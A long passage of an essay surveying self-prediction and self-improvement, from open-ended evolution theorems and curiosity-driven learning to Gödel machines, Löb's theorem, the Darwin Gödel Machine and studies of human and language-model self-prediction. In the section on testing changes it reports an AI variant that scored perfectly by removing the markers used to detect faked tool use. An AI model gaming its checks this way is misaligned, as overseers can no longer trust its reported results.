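The organisms that did better were completely predictable to anyone who could see the whole system. The four-cell organism has eight rule entries, and its environment has six cells. Each of these eighteen elements has two possible values, so the whole system has 2¹⁸ = 262,144 possible states and must repeat within that many steps. Its organism is "unbounded" only in that it goes longer without repeating than the sixteen steps an isolated ring would allow. Adams and colleagues accept that only a part of a system can be open-ended by their definition.

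A person is also part of a larger system, and much of what is new in her life comes from outside her. As Ismael argued, this makes it hard for her to predict herself. But an outside observer could predict one of these organisms without making it any less open-ended.

### A theorem about adapted states

Hernández-Orozco, Hernández-Quiroz and Zenil (2018), in *Undecidability and Irreducibility Conditions for Open Ended Evolution and Emergence*, reach a seemingly opposite conclusion. They consider systems that have unlimited room and whose state at any time can be computed by a program from the starting state. They first define such a system as open-ended if every state is eventually followed by a more complex one.

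How demanding this condition is depends on what "complex" means. The usual measure is the length of the shortest program that prints a given string of symbols. By this measure the counting program is open-ended, because it keeps reaching numbers that take longer and longer programs to print. A record of a million coin tosses also scores very highly, because usually no program much shorter than the record itself can print it.

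Hernández-Orozco and colleagues prefer measures by which random strings count as simple. One is sophistication, which splits a nearly shortest description of a string into a program that captures the string's structure and the data the program works on, and counts only the program's length. For the coin tosses, the program is little more than "print the following", so their sophistication is close to zero. A string of a million ones also scores close to zero, because a very short program prints it. Coarse sophistication is similar but adds a penalty when the description is longer than necessary. A third measure, busy beaver logical depth, depends on how long a computer takes to produce the string from a short description.

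Hernández-Orozco and colleagues also define *strong* open-ended evolution, which adds the requirement that complexity doesn't keep dropping back as the system runs. The counting program fails this test because it keeps reaching numbers that are either very regular or random, both of which are simple by the new measures.

They then define a state as adapted if a short program, no longer than a fixed length ε, can compute the environment from it. In their example, an organism has to find food on a grid, and it is adapted if a short set of rules can turn the information in its DNA into the food's coordinates. The environment may keep changing, so the organism may be adapted only at certain times, which they call δ₁, δ₂, δ₃ and so on without end.

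Their theorem is that if the adapted states show strong open-ended evolution, no program can compute the adapted times. The proof starts from the assumption that some program can, returning the time δᵢ when given the number *i*. That program and *i* together then describe δᵢ. The program is the same for every *i*, and infinitely many values of *i* have no much shorter description. Since sophistication counts only the program, at those values it can't exceed the program's length by more than a term that grows like log log *i*, which is about 5 when *i* is a billion.

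The state at a given time is about as complex as the time itself, because the rule and the starting state are fixed and only the time varies. The complexity of the adapted states would therefore keep dropping back to a low level, so the process would not qualify as strong open-ended evolution.

The theorem applies only to the adapted times, though Hernández-Orozco and colleagues infer from it that the future behaviour of such systems is unpredictable. Anyone can still find the system's state at a given step by running it that far, as with Syrakos's trillion steps. An immortal farmer of this kind could compute what she will plant in any given year by simulating herself, and still have no general method for identifying the years in which her planting will suit the climate. Perfect self-prediction requires only that she know what she will plant. Over ten years, she would also have only ten plantings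 to assess, and some short program prints the right ten answers, even if she doesn't know which program it is.

Someone could compute every state and still be unable to list the adapted ones, because it can be impossible to establish that a state is not adapted. To test a state, we run every program of length up to ε on it and see whether any of them produces the environment. If one does, the state is adapted. If none has so far but some are still running, one of them might yet succeed.

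The same test raises a doubt about how widely the theorem applies. If we can compute both the system and its environment, we can work through all the states, testing each for longer and longer, and write down every success. This would produce an endless list of adapted times, though not in order. Yet Hernández-Orozco and colleagues deduce from their theorem that no algorithm can produce such a list. It seems to follow that strong open-ended evolution can't occur when both the system and its environment are computable. Their only example, based on a model of evolution by the mathematician Gregory Chaitin, is a system that no computer could run, because its rule requires solving the halting problem.

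If this is right, the theorem shows that no process we could simulate is open-ended in the strong sense. It doesn't show that such processes are unpredictable. If someone managed to simulate evolution, a biologist would more likely give up the definition than conclude that evolution wasn't open-ended.

### New to whom?

In *Emergence in artificial life*, Gershenson (2022) accepts that open-ended evolution requires undecidability, but denies that emergence in general does. He calls something emergent if it involves information that is present at one scale and absent at another, as life is present in a cell but not in its molecules. He measures emergence by how unpredictable the next symbol in a sequence is, from 0 if it is certain to 1 if earlier symbols are no guide to it. A series of fair coin flips therefore scores 1, so this kind of novelty can't be enough for growth.

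Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, add a second requirement to exclude cases like the coin. By their definition, a process is open-ended for an observer if what it produces is both novel and learnable. The observer has seen the first *t* products and tries to predict a later one, number *T*. Let ℓ(*t*, *T*) be the size of the error the observer should expect to make. The two requirements are:

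- **Novelty:** for any *t* and any later *T*, there is a still later *T*′ with ℓ(*t*, *T*′) > ℓ(*t*, *T*).
- **Learnability:** if the observer sees more products before *T*, so that *t* rises to *t*′, then ℓ(*t*′, *T*) < ℓ(*t*, *T*).

Hughes and colleagues give the example of a research student who reads the papers of another laboratory. Suppose that after reading *t* papers, his error in predicting paper *T* is *T* − *t*. After ten papers, his error is 10 for the twentieth and 20 for the thirtieth, so the papers are novel. After fifteen, his error for the twentieth falls to 5, so they are also learnable.

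A television showing random static fails the test. The viewer soon learns that every pattern is equally likely, and from then on later patterns are no harder to predict than earlier ones. If someone repeatedly switches to a new channel at random, the viewer may keep being surprised, but nothing learned from the old channels helps predict the next one.

A perfect predictor makes no errors, so ℓ is always 0. Novelty would require 0 to be greater than 0, and learnability would require 0 to be less than 0. Nothing is novel or learnable for this observer, so no process is open-ended for it.

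AlphaZero, a program that learned Go by playing against itself, shows how open-endedness can depend on the observer. During training, it kept finding ways of playing that human experts didn't expect but could learn from. Hughes and colleagues imagine an oracle that already knows an unbeatable strategy and judges AlphaZero only by how often it wins against that strategy. The oracle never finds anything new in AlphaZero's play. An average player eventually finds the program's moves so strange that he can no longer learn from them. The training is therefore open-ended for the experts but not for the oracle or the average player.

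AlphaZero improved by the same amount regardless of who was watching. Similarly, if an alien had foreseen every species on Earth, the first birds would still have been a new kind of animal. It would be strange to count an observer's prior knowledge as a shortcoming of evolution or the program. The definition measures what an observer can gain from a process, much as calling a lecture "instructive" describes what an audience can learn from it.

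This definition suits Hughes and colleagues because they want AI systems to make discoveries that people can understand and use, so they treat human observers as the most important ones. But we can't use the definition to decide whether a process is producing anything new in itself. To decide that, we have to compare what the process produces with what it produced before, and a perfect predictor can make this comparison as well as anyone.

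Hughes and colleagues also allow the agent to observe itself, which makes the matter less simple. Their example is someone who has a series of sudden insights, each of which surprises her and helps her reach the next. AlphaGo, an earlier Go program, also learned by observing itself. Its search found moves that its current way of playing had not favoured, and it adjusted its play accordingly.

A perfect self-predictor couldn't improve in this way. It would know from the start everything its later searches would lead it to do, so its moves would never surprise it, and its behaviour would not be open-ended for it. This is a loss for an agent that depends on such surprises, though it could still improve its physical skills by practising.

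The result also depends on what the agent is trying to predict. Hughes and colleagues let observers choose which features of a product matter to them, as long as they choose before they know anything about the process. The music student with the ten-year record can predict every evening on which she will play the quartet. If she is interested in how the quartet will sound to her, she may still be wrong about that, and each year of listening may help her predict the next. Her musical life could then be open-ended for her, even though she can predict everything she will do in it.

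### The dark room

An agent that can no longer be surprised might have no reason to do anything. This is a familiar difficulty for predictive processing, the theory that the mind's central aim is to minimise errors in its predictions. Sun and Firestone (2020), in *The Dark Room Problem*, ask why such a mind wouldn't find a dark, silent room and stay there, since so little happens in the room that its predictions would almost never be wrong.

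The philosopher Colin Klein points out, in a passage that Sun and Firestone quote, that hunger in a dark room is easy to predict: "I will get more and more hungry, and then die." A mind that cared only about prediction error would therefore have no reason to leave the room, even to avoid starving.

The neuroscientist Karl Friston, who developed a leading version of the theory, replies that dark rooms do surprise creatures like us. *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem* (Friston, Thornton and Clark, 2012) presents the debate as a conversation among the three, in which Friston argues that surprise depends on what an agent expects as well as on what reaches its senses. An agent that expects a stimulating world will be surprised by a dark room. Some animals have evolved to live in caves, and they find the dark normal.

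This reply makes self-prediction the source of motivation. On this view, people leave dark rooms because they predict that they are not the kind of creature that stays in one. Sun and Firestone object that the reply is either false or empty. People probably don't make such predictions about themselves. And if the theory's defenders can add a prediction whenever they need one, the theory can explain anything. They could say that people dance because they predict that they won't keep still, and give to charity because they predict that they will do good deeds. Sun and Firestone compare this to the psychologist B. F. Skinner's suggestion that people talk to themselves because they find it rewarding. The linguist Noam Chomsky complained that "reinforcement" explained nothing when Skinner used it this way.

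The theory also doesn't easily distinguish wanting from expecting. It treats a thirsty woman's desire for water as a prediction that she is drinking. The prediction is wrong because she isn't drinking yet, and she can correct the error by fetching a glass. But she could also correct it with less effort by predicting that she will stay thirsty. One answer is that some predictions are fixed, so she can't drop them, but people do drop this one when they are fasting or on hunger strike.

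Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark, in *Controlled Optimism*, answer that the mind gives some predictions more weight than others. A few have this weight from birth, and others acquire it through habit or from parents and friends. No fixed ranking decides which prediction wins, so a hunger striker's commitment could outweigh her expectation of a full stomach. This plausibly describes a hunger strike, but unless we know beforehand which predictions carry the most weight, we are only redescribing what she did. Klein, in *What do predictive coders want?*, argues that the proposed solutions either don't fit the evidence or require calculations that no brain could carry out.

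A perfect self-predictor, by contrast, makes no errors about what it will do, whether it is in the dark room or at a carnival, so the aim of reducing such errors gives it no reason to prefer one to the other. This is still true if its predictions bring about its actions. Like the conformist, it would then be right whether it predicted that it would stay or leave, so it would need some other aim to choose between them.

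A strong expectation of living in a busy world would help explain why the agent avoids dull places, but not why it actively explores new ones. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* distinguishes these two questions. Seth, Millidge and colleagues (2020), in *Curious Inferences*, propose an answer to the second. If an agent wants to reduce its errors over the long run, it should explore now, because what it learns will help it predict better later. Sun and Firestone doubt that this explains why people read poetry or ride rollercoasters. The proposal also gives no reason to explore to a perfect predictor, which has no later errors to reduce.

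### Curiosity as progress

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber began designing curious machines around 1990. A simple way to make a machine curious is to reward it for its prediction errors, so that it looks for things it can't yet predict. But such a machine could watch television static forever, because it would always make errors there. Schmidhuber therefore proposed rewarding the machine for progress, meaning how much its errors fall as it learns.

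Suppose an hour of study reduces the machine's error on a new puzzle from 10 to 7. It earns a reward of 3. If it spends the hour watching static, its error stays at 10 and it earns nothing. It also earns nothing in a dark room once it has learned what the room is like, so it has a reason to leave even without a special prediction that it dislikes the dark. It moves to whatever it can currently learn fastest, and moves on once it has learned that.

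A machine that could already predict everything would have an error of 0 from start to finish wherever it went. It would get no reward from the puzzle, the static or the dark room. If progress in prediction were its only motive, it would have no more reason to explore than to sit still.

A perfect self-predictor need not be in this position. Like the agent with the sealed envelope, it can still learn things that make no difference to what it does. At an aquarium, for example, it can get better at predicting how the octopus will move, so it can be curious about the octopus, though not about its own next action.

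Few agents have curiosity as their only motive. Someone may reread a novel she knows almost by heart because she loves it, and a father gets up in the night because his daughter is hungry, even if she has woken at the same time every night for a month.

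## Can an agent rewrite itself without foreseeing the result?

Schmidhuber's curious machines look for things to learn, but their designer decides how they learn. In 2003 he described a machine that can also rewrite the program it learns with. He called it a Gödel machine because it uses the logician Kurt Gödel's method of self-reference. It changes its own code only when it has proved that the change is worth making, and it can prove this without predicting everything the new code will do.

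### Proof before change

Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, describe the design in detail. The machine starts with a problem solver, which deals with the world, and a proof searcher, which looks for improvements. The proof searcher has axioms describing the hardware, the environment, the rewards and the machine's own initial code. They also define the machine's utility, which is the total reward it can expect from now until the end of its life. A rewrite then happens like this:

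1. The proof searcher works through possible proofs. It looks for a theorem stating that running a certain rewriting program at a certain time will bring more expected utility than carrying on without it.
2. When it finds a proof, a checker confirms that the proof is valid and that the time for the switch hasn't passed.
3. The machine runs the rewriting program, which may change almost anything in its memory, including the proof searcher.

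Suppose the machine has 10,000 steps left and earns 1 point for each puzzle it solves. Its present solver needs ten steps per puzzle, so it would earn 1,000 points. If it spends 500 steps installing a solver that needs only five, it has 9,500 steps left and earns 1,900. The machine can prove this without knowing the answer to any puzzle. But if it waited, it might find a better rewrite, so the proof must also show that waiting isn't worth more.

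The machine predicts that the change is worth making without predicting each later action, much as people could expect Deep Blue to win without predicting its moves.

Schmidhuber proved that every such rewrite is optimal, in the sense that the machine could not have done better by waiting for an alternative. His theorem assumes that the axioms are consistent, but they also need to be true. Axioms stating that the puzzles will keep coming may be consistent even if the puzzles stop tomorrow, in which case the machine will install a solver it never uses.

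*A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (Lu, 2026) gives a small example of a rewrite with a guarantee. An agent relies on a teacher who answers yes or no about whole numbers, and it wants to replace the teacher with its own solver. The agent knows that the teacher checks a fixed subset of the last three binary digits and says yes if an odd number of the digits in that subset are 1. This leaves eight possible rules.

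The agent asks about 3, 5 and 6, and the teacher answers no, yes, yes. Two rules fit these answers, one that uses the last two digits and one that uses only the third from last. The rules disagree about 1, so the agent still needs the teacher. If it had asked about 1 instead of 6, only one rule would have been left. It could then have dropped the teacher, certain of being right about every number even though it had worked out the answers for only a few.

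This guarantee depends on knowing the possible rules beforehand. Lu proves that no general procedure can take the code of any set of candidate rules and find a finite list of questions that is sure to tell them apart. Such a procedure would solve the halting problem.

### What the machine has to ignore

A Gödel machine misses some good rewrites. Schmidhuber accepts that even with unlimited computing power it "must ignore those self-improvements whose effectiveness it cannot prove" (quoted in Hegelich, Prenkaj and colleagues, 2026, *Co-Recursive Semantic Self-Extension*). For example, a faster solver might be correct as long as a certain rare case never arises. If it never does, but the axioms are too weak to prove this, the machine may have to keep the slower solver. In practice, a more common problem is probably that a proof exists but would take longer than the machine's lifetime to find.

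The machine's values are also hard to change. It may replace its utility function only if it can prove that the new one is better according to the old one. A hunter who worked like this could come to think hunting wrong only after proving that this change of mind would bring him more of what a hunter wants.

Hegelich and colleagues propose a bolder machine that uses its failed proofs. If it gets stuck on an intermediate claim, it tries two extended sets of axioms, one with the claim and one with its negation. They prove that if the original question is undecidable from the axioms and the machine has reduced it to simpler claims, at least one of those claims is also undecidable. The axioms then stay consistent whether the machine adds that claim or its negation.

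But the machine can't generally tell whether a claim is undecidable or just hard to prove, so it may adopt an axiom that contradicts the others. Even a consistent new axiom may be false. If the machine adds "this rewrite is useful" to its axioms, it can prove that the rewrite is useful even if it isn't. Adding axioms lets the machine prove more than its first axioms allowed, but its proofs no longer guarantee that a rewrite is useful.

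### Löb's theorem and trust in successors

Proof is also hard to use when an agent wants to hand over to a successor that will make its own decisions. The obstacle is a theorem that limits how far a formal system can establish its own reliability. In 1955, the logician Martin Löb proved that a system strong enough for arithmetic can prove "if this system can prove P, then P is true" only for statements P that it can already prove.

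Suppose a system T does prove "if T can prove P, then P". The argument goes as follows:

1. By Gödel's method, we can write a sentence L that means "if T can prove L, then P".
2. If T can prove L, it can also prove that it can prove L, because it can check the proof. From these two results it can prove P.
3. T can follow this reasoning itself, so it proves "if T can prove L, then T can prove P".
4. We supposed that T also proves "if T can prove P, then P". So it proves "if T can prove L, then P", which is L itself.
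5. Since T has now proved L, it can prove P, as in the second step.

In 2013, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff applied this to an agent that acts only on proof. The agent wants to build a successor that takes an action only after proving, in the same formal system, that the action is safe. The agent can see that all its successor's actions will be provably safe, but to conclude that they will be safe, it has to trust the system's proofs. By Löb's theorem, it can prove that this trust is justified only for actions it can already prove safe. It would therefore have to check its successor's actions one by one, even though it wanted a successor that could handle situations it hadn't thought of.

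Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares returned to the problem in 2015 and called the ability to approve a successor without knowing exactly what it will do "Vingean reflection", after Vernor Vinge. The problem can arise even for an agent that never rewrites itself, because its future self is also a successor whose reasoning it has to trust.

A Gödel machine faces the same obstacle when the value of a rewrite depends on what the new version will later prove. Schmidhuber argued that a valid proof takes all later rewrites into account, so the machine doesn't need a separate proof about them. This is correct if the machine finds such a proof, but Löb's theorem rules out some of these proofs. The faster puzzle solver isn't affected, because the machine can calculate the solver's value directly.

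The best-known way round the obstacle is to give each successor a weaker system. Let T₀ be ordinary arithmetic, let T₁ be T₀ plus an axiom that whatever T₀ proves is true, let T₂ be T₁ plus the same kind of axiom about T₁, and so on. An agent that uses T₁₀ can trust a successor that uses T₉, which can trust one that uses T₈. But each generation can prove less than its parent, and after ten handovers the last one can't approve a successor at all. Starting with T₁₀₀₀ only delays this until after the thousandth handover.

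Another approach replaces proof with probability. In 2013, Paul Christiano and others described how a system could assign probabilities to statements about its own probabilities and be almost exactly right about them. Logical inductors also come to trust their later selves approximately, and Zhang and colleagues settle for approximate trust over a limited number of simulated steps. But small risks add up. If each rewrite independently has a 1% chance of being a serious mistake, an agent has about a 37% chance of making a hundred rewrites without one.

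### Trying changes out

Most engineers who build self-rewriting programs have given up on proof and test the programs' changes instead. The best-known example is the Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang, Jeff Clune and others described in 2025. It starts with one coding agent, a program that uses a language model to write software. The agent can edit the code around the language model, but the model never changes.

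In each round, the system picks an agent from an archive. A language model reads some of that agent's failed attempts at programming problems and suggests an improvement, and the agent then edits its own code to make it. The system tests the new variant and adds it to the archive as long as it can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent. The system is more likely to pick agents with high scores and few offspring.

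The researchers reported that after 80 rounds the best score rose from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs to fix, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which uses several programming languages. Among other things, the agents acquired better editing tools and began to compare several attempted solutions. Some ancestors of the best variant scored worse than their own parents. A Gödel machine could have made those changes only if it had first proved that they would lead to something better.

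SWE-bench Verified has since lost much of its standing. In February 2026, OpenAI reported that leading models had been trained on some of its problems, and that at least 59.4% of the 138 problems it audited had tests that reject correct solutions. Epoch AI, a research organisation, rated the benchmark "Flawed" in September 2026, on its page *SWE-bench Verified*. The Darwin Gödel Machine used the same language model throughout, so its first and last agents had the same chance to benefit from any exposure to the problems in training. That exposure alone probably doesn't explain the rise in score, but it is hard to say how much real skill a score of 50% represents.

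Testing can also reward the wrong change. In one experiment, researchers wanted agents to stop faking tool use. One variant got a perfect score by removing the markers used to detect the faking.

Later systems change how the variants are chosen. The Huxley Gödel Machine, which Zhang and colleagues mention, estimates an agent's promise from all its descendants, since an agent that solves problems well may be poor at improving itself. In the Red Queen Gödel Machine (2026), the evaluators evolve along with the agents, in separate periods so that the standard doesn't shift constantly. This comes closer to a change of values than anything a Gödel machine would normally allow, although the standards belong to the system that selects the agents and not necessarily to the agents.

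Self-revision isn't always worthwhile, even when it works. In an experiment with simulated teachers, Lu compared programs that decide which questions a learner should ask, and measured the average share of future answers that were already certain while the learner was still asking. After a change in the mix of questions the learner would face, a program that never revised itself scored 9%, and one that kept revising itself scored 50%. But a simple fixed method, which always chose the question that looked most useful at the time, scored 53% and consulted about a sixty-fifth as many examples.

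### Can an agent outgrow its own description?

An agent that can change any part of itself needs some description of itself to work from. In the late 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann designed a self-reproducing machine on this principle. One part builds whatever a tape describes, another copies the tape, and a third controls both. The tape describes all three parts, so the machine can build a complete copy of itself and attach a copy of the tape. If an accident adds the description of a fourth part to the tape, the offspring will have a part its parent lacked, so a machine can produce something more complex than itself.

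Zhang and colleagues apply this idea to programs. They call a program introspective if it can simulate its own code for a limited number of steps, and Kleene's recursion theorem guarantees that such programs exist. They prove that if a finite program can work out and make any given edit to itself without getting its code from outside, it must contain a full description of itself and a means of expanding that description. This is because even an edit that changes nothing requires the program to write out its whole text.

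They also claim that an introspective program can turn itself into any other program. But their proof gives the program a special rewriting rule that counts through every possible text until it reaches the right one, a method that would also eventually produce *Hamlet*. Under their definitions, each version computes the next using rules it already contains, so a given program has only one line of successors, and most texts will never appear in it. The proof shows only that for any text there is some rule that would produce it.

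They also prove that no algorithm can tell, for every program, whether it performs well enough to count as an improvement. This follows from a generalisation of the halting problem, but it depends on judging programs only by their outputs. By that standard the faster puzzle solver is no improvement, because it gives the same answers. The "introspection threshold" in the paper's subtitle is a level of self-modelling a system would need to keep improving itself. Zhang and colleagues present it as a conjecture and don't claim that passing it would guarantee better performance.

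Suppose each version of an agent can compute and can consult some fixed source of answers, A, such as a database. Lu proves that if the whole line of successors always reaches an answer to some class of yes-or-no questions, an ordinary program with access to A could answer them too. This is true even if the agent keeps rewriting the part of itself that does the rewriting, because one program can simulate the entire process, treating every new version as data to run. So if A is itself computable, no amount of self-revision will let an agent solve the halting problem.

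This limit still allows a great deal, since it excludes nothing that a computer could work out with unlimited time and memory. In one of Lu's examples, an agent stores every answer it works out, so the range of questions it can answer quickly grows forever. The first version's code and all the agent's future inputs determine every later version, but the first version can't quickly answer all the questions that the thousandth can.

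Hegelich and colleagues reach a stricter conclusion by measuring information instead of ability. They consider a closed agent, which has a fixed starting state, a fixed rule for changing itself, and no outside input. They prove that such an agent can't keep adding new information to its history forever. By their definition, a rewrite adds new information if no short program could compute it from the earlier versions.

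If an agent's rewrites all follow from its starting state and rule, they can't all add new information. Suppose the starting state and rule take up a million bits. A program can print the agent's whole history over two million rewrites by storing those million bits, plus about 42 more for the number of rewrites, and running the agent. If each rewrite added at least one bit of new information, the shortest program that prints this history would have to be at least two million bits long, but this one is much shorter.

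The proof is sound, but this kind of novelty has little to do with growth. An agent could produce it forever by tossing coins, while a mathematician who spent her life deriving theorems from fixed axioms by a fixed method would produce almost none, however much she learned. Hegelich and colleagues themselves note that a short program can generate endless states that seem new to an observer inside the process.

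They suggest that agents can keep receiving new information from each other, using an external memory that can grow without limit. Such a memory would let a group avoid repeating itself, but if the group were closed and followed fixed rules, the theorem would apply to it as well. The new information would have to come from outside the group or from chance.

Most agents are not closed. The agent that will give up its religion after an argument with its friend gets that argument from outside. But if its ten-year record also lists every change it will make to its own code, those changes will add no information in this sense, because a short program could copy them from the record. The agent would still have to make the changes before it could do what they allow.

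## Do people and machines that predict themselves change less?

No person or machine has ever predicted itself perfectly, so the studies below all concern imperfect self-prediction. But if foreseeing one's own behaviour made change harder, people and machines that foresee a little of theirs might already show some sign of this.

### People who predict what they will do

In 1980, the psychologist Steven Sherman published three experiments under the title *On the Self-Erasing Nature of Errors of Prediction*. In the best-known one, a caller asked residents of Bloomington, Indiana, whether they would agree, if asked, to spend three hours collecting money for the American Cancer Society. About 48% predicted that they would. A few days later, a different caller made the actual request, and 31% agreed. In a comparison group that had not been asked for a prediction, only 4% agreed.

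The forecasts were therefore 44 percentage points away from what people would have done if they hadn't been asked to forecast, but only 17 points away from what the forecasters went on to do, because making the forecast had changed their behavior. This is what Sherman meant by a self-erasing error.

His other two experiments asked people to do something they would rather refuse, either write an essay defending a view they disagreed with or sing the American national anthem over the telephone. Fewer people predicted that they would comply than actually complied in the comparison groups, and those who had made a prediction then complied less often. In all three experiments, people predicted that they would behave as they thought they should, and then came closer to doing so.

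In 1987, Anthony Greenwald and others reported that 87% of the students they asked to predict whether they would vote went on to vote, compared with 62% of those they didn't ask. Later studies found much smaller effects. Smith, Gerber and Orlich repeated the experiment with far more people and found no effect (*Self-Prophecy Effects and Voter Turnout*, 2003).

Wood, Conner and colleagues (2016) combined 116 published tests in *The Impact of Asking Intention or Self-Prediction Questions on Subsequent Behavior*. The average effect of asking was 0.24 standard deviations. If half of a group would have done something anyway, an effect of this size would raise the share to about 60%. The effect was larger for easy and socially desirable behaviour, and none of the usual explanations had much support. Rodrigues, O'Brien and colleagues (2015), in *The Question-Behavior Effect*, included only randomised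 health trials and found an average effect of 0.09, which would raise the share from 50% to about 54%. They also found signs that researchers were more likely to publish successful trials than unsuccessful ones.

Predicting one's own conduct probably does affect it, but usually not by much. The people in Bloomington were slightly like the conformist agent, which does whatever is forecast, rather than contrarians. This made them change more, since many who would otherwise have refused the charity agreed to help. The same tendency could keep someone from changing if she predicts that she won't, as with Patty, who expects to start smoking again.

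### Expecting to stay the same

People seem to predict that they will stay much the same. In *The End of History Illusion*, Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2013) surveyed more than 19,000 adults aged 18 to 68, most of them visitors to the website of a French television programme. Some answered a questionnaire about their personality, values or tastes as they would have ten years earlier, and others answered as they expected to in ten years' time. The researchers compared, for example, the change that 33-year-olds predicted with the change that 43-year-olds remembered. At every age, people remembered more change than those ten years younger predicted.

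People might remember more change than actually happened, so the researchers also used an American survey that had measured the same people's personalities twice, about ten years apart. They concluded that people forecast too little change and remembered roughly the right amount.

A statistical objection to this method is that a sensible forecaster could seem to have the illusion. Suppose a woman scores 4 out of 7 for extraversion and thinks she will score either 3 or 5 in ten years, with equal probability. Her best single forecast is 4, so the questionnaire records her as expecting no change, although she is certain that she will change. She is like the agent who knows that asking a neighbour about the mountain road will change its credence, but not in which direction.

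Another of the experiments avoids this objection. People said they would pay an average of $129 to see their current favourite band in ten years, but only $80 for a concert now by their favourite band from ten years ago. Uncertainty about future tastes is a reason to offer less for the future concert. The illusion may not extend to everything about a person, though. Harris and Busseri (2019) followed Americans over three waves of a survey and did not find it for life satisfaction.

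If Quoidbach and colleagues are right, people's personalities and values change even when they predict they won't, so a mistaken forecast of stability isn't enough to bring it about. But the researchers didn't follow the forecasters over time or compare them with people who made no forecast, so we can't tell whether predicting little change made them change less.

### People who set out to change

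Some people do expect to change because they intend to. A goal is different from a forecast, but someone who plans to be more outgoing by the summer has an idea of her later self and can try to become that person.

*Volitional Personality Trait Change* (Hudson and Fraley, 2015) reports two 16-week experiments with fewer than 300 American students in all. The students said which traits they wanted to change, then rated their personality and daily behaviour every week. Those who wanted to become more extraverted, for instance, tended to report becoming slightly more so. The researchers also asked some students to write plans. General plans did not help, but plans of the form "if I am in this situation, I will do that" seemed to work better.

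In *You Have to Follow Through*, a 15-week study of 377 students, Hudson and others (2019) offered small weekly challenges, such as saying hello to someone new. Students could accept as many as they liked. The number they completed predicted how much their traits would change, but the number they accepted didn't.

The largest trial, *Changing Personality Traits with the Help of a Digital Personality Change Intervention* (Stieger, Flückiger and colleagues, 2021), gave 1,523 adults a smartphone coach for three months. Their self-ratings moved about half a standard deviation in the direction they wanted. Friends and relatives noticed the change in people who wanted more of a trait, but not clearly in those who wanted less. These outside reports matter because most of the evidence is self-report, and someone who expects to become calmer may rate herself as calmer without having changed.

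These trials support the view that some changes still happen even when they are foreseen. Anyone can describe beforehand what an outgoing person does at a party, much as the wine merchant can describe his customer's taste, but the students who improved had to go to the parties.

### A robot that models its body

People's self-predictions are mixed up with hopes and intentions. Researchers who build machines can control what a self-model contains and what it is for.

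In *Resilient Machines Through Continuous Self-Modeling* (2006), Josh Bongard, Victor Zykov and Hod Lipson described a four-legged robot with eight motorised joints. Nobody had told it how its parts fitted together, and it worked this out by experiment:

1. The robot made a movement and recorded how its body tilted.
2. Its computer constructed several models of a body that would have produced those readings.
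3. It picked the next movement by looking for one about which the models disagreed most, and used the result to improve them.
4. After sixteen movements, it took the best model and tried out ways of walking in simulation.
5. It then used the best of these to walk.

When the researchers shortened one of the robot's legs, the readings no longer matched the model. The robot revised the model, searched for a new way of walking in simulation, and limped forward. It had no gaits prepared for different kinds of damage.

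Self-prediction helped the robot learn a new ability by letting it try movements in its model without making them. This was useful because each trial on a damaged body takes time and risks more damage. *On the Origins of Self-Modeling* (2022) gives a similar reason to expect more complex robots to benefit more from self-models. A machine can improve without self-prediction, as the Darwin Gödel Machine did by testing its variants, but the robot would have found a new gait much more slowly without it.

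### Networks that become easier to predict

Premakumar, Vaiana and colleagues (2024), in *Unexpected Benefits of Self-Modeling in Neural Systems*, found what looks like the opposite. They trained neural networks to sort handwritten digits, small colour photographs or film reviews. A neural network passes numbers through layers of simple units, and training adjusts the strengths of the connections between them, called weights, until the outputs are good. Some of the networks also had to output the values of their own hidden units.

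Training tried to make the following total as small as possible:

total = *w*₁ × (error in sorting) + *w*₂ × (average squared error in self-prediction).

Training can reduce a network's self-prediction error either by improving its predictions or by making the network easier to predict. Suppose a hidden unit has the value 2 for half the pictures and 8 for the rest, and the network always predicts 5. It is wrong by 3 each time, so the squared error is 9. Training can make the network predict 2 or 8 correctly depending on the picture. It can also change the unit's values to 4 and 6, so that the same prediction of 5 is wrong by only 1 and the squared error falls to 1.

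Premakumar and colleagues found signs of this in all three tasks. In the networks that predicted themselves, the last layer's weights were more tightly bunched, and an estimate of how many dimensions the network effectively used was lower. The more training emphasized self-prediction, the lower this estimate usually was. They removed the self-predicting outputs before measuring, so the networks they compared were the same size.

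Simplicity mostly did little harm to the networks' accuracy, which barely changed for digits, did not improve for photographs, and rose slightly for film reviews. But when self-prediction had a very high weight, training pushed the smallest digit networks so strongly towards predictability that they failed to learn to recognise digits.

The experiment is limited as evidence about change. The networks predicted their units' current values, not what they would do later. The comparison networks had no second task, so some of the simplification might have come from having any second task, not from self-prediction in particular. A simpler network also doesn't necessarily change less, and nobody tested whether these networks were harder to train on something new.

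The robot and the networks differ because of what they could adjust. The robot could reduce its prediction errors only by improving its model, because it couldn't restore its leg to match its old model, and it made predictions in order to walk. In the networks, training could adjust both the predictor and what it predicted, and it rewarded accurate self-prediction for its own sake. This is a mild version of the dark room problem. But Self-AIXI gets no reward for being easy to predict.

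People can also adjust both their predictions and their behavior to make the two match. A man who has predicted that he will help a charity can make his prediction accurate by helping. If he valued being right about himself above everything else, he would do best to predict something easy and do it every day.

### Language models that predict their answers

A language model is a neural network trained to continue text, and it can answer questions about itself. Its training text includes a great deal about AI systems, so a correct answer might come from general knowledge. If an outside observer with the same evidence could not have given that answer, the model has what philosophers call privileged access to itself.

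Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, designed the test that most later studies start from. They asked a model questions such as "If someone gave you this sentence to complete, what would be the second letter of your answer?" Then they gave it the sentence separately and checked whether its prediction was right. They also asked whether it would give an even number, or choose the option that made more money. The model had to answer without writing out any reasoning.

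At first the models were about as accurate as always guessing the most common answer. The researchers then trained them further on 30,000 examples of their own behaviour and tested them on new kinds of material. The average accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-4o rose from 32.6% to 49.4%.

For comparison, the researchers fine-tuned a second model to predict the first, using the same number of examples of the first model's behaviour. Meta's Llama 70B predicted itself correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, though more capable, predicted Llama correctly only 31.8% of the time. Llama predicted GPT-4o correctly 36.6% of the time, compared with GPT-4o's 49.4% on itself. Training on more examples didn't close the gap, since GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting Llama levelled off at about 35%.

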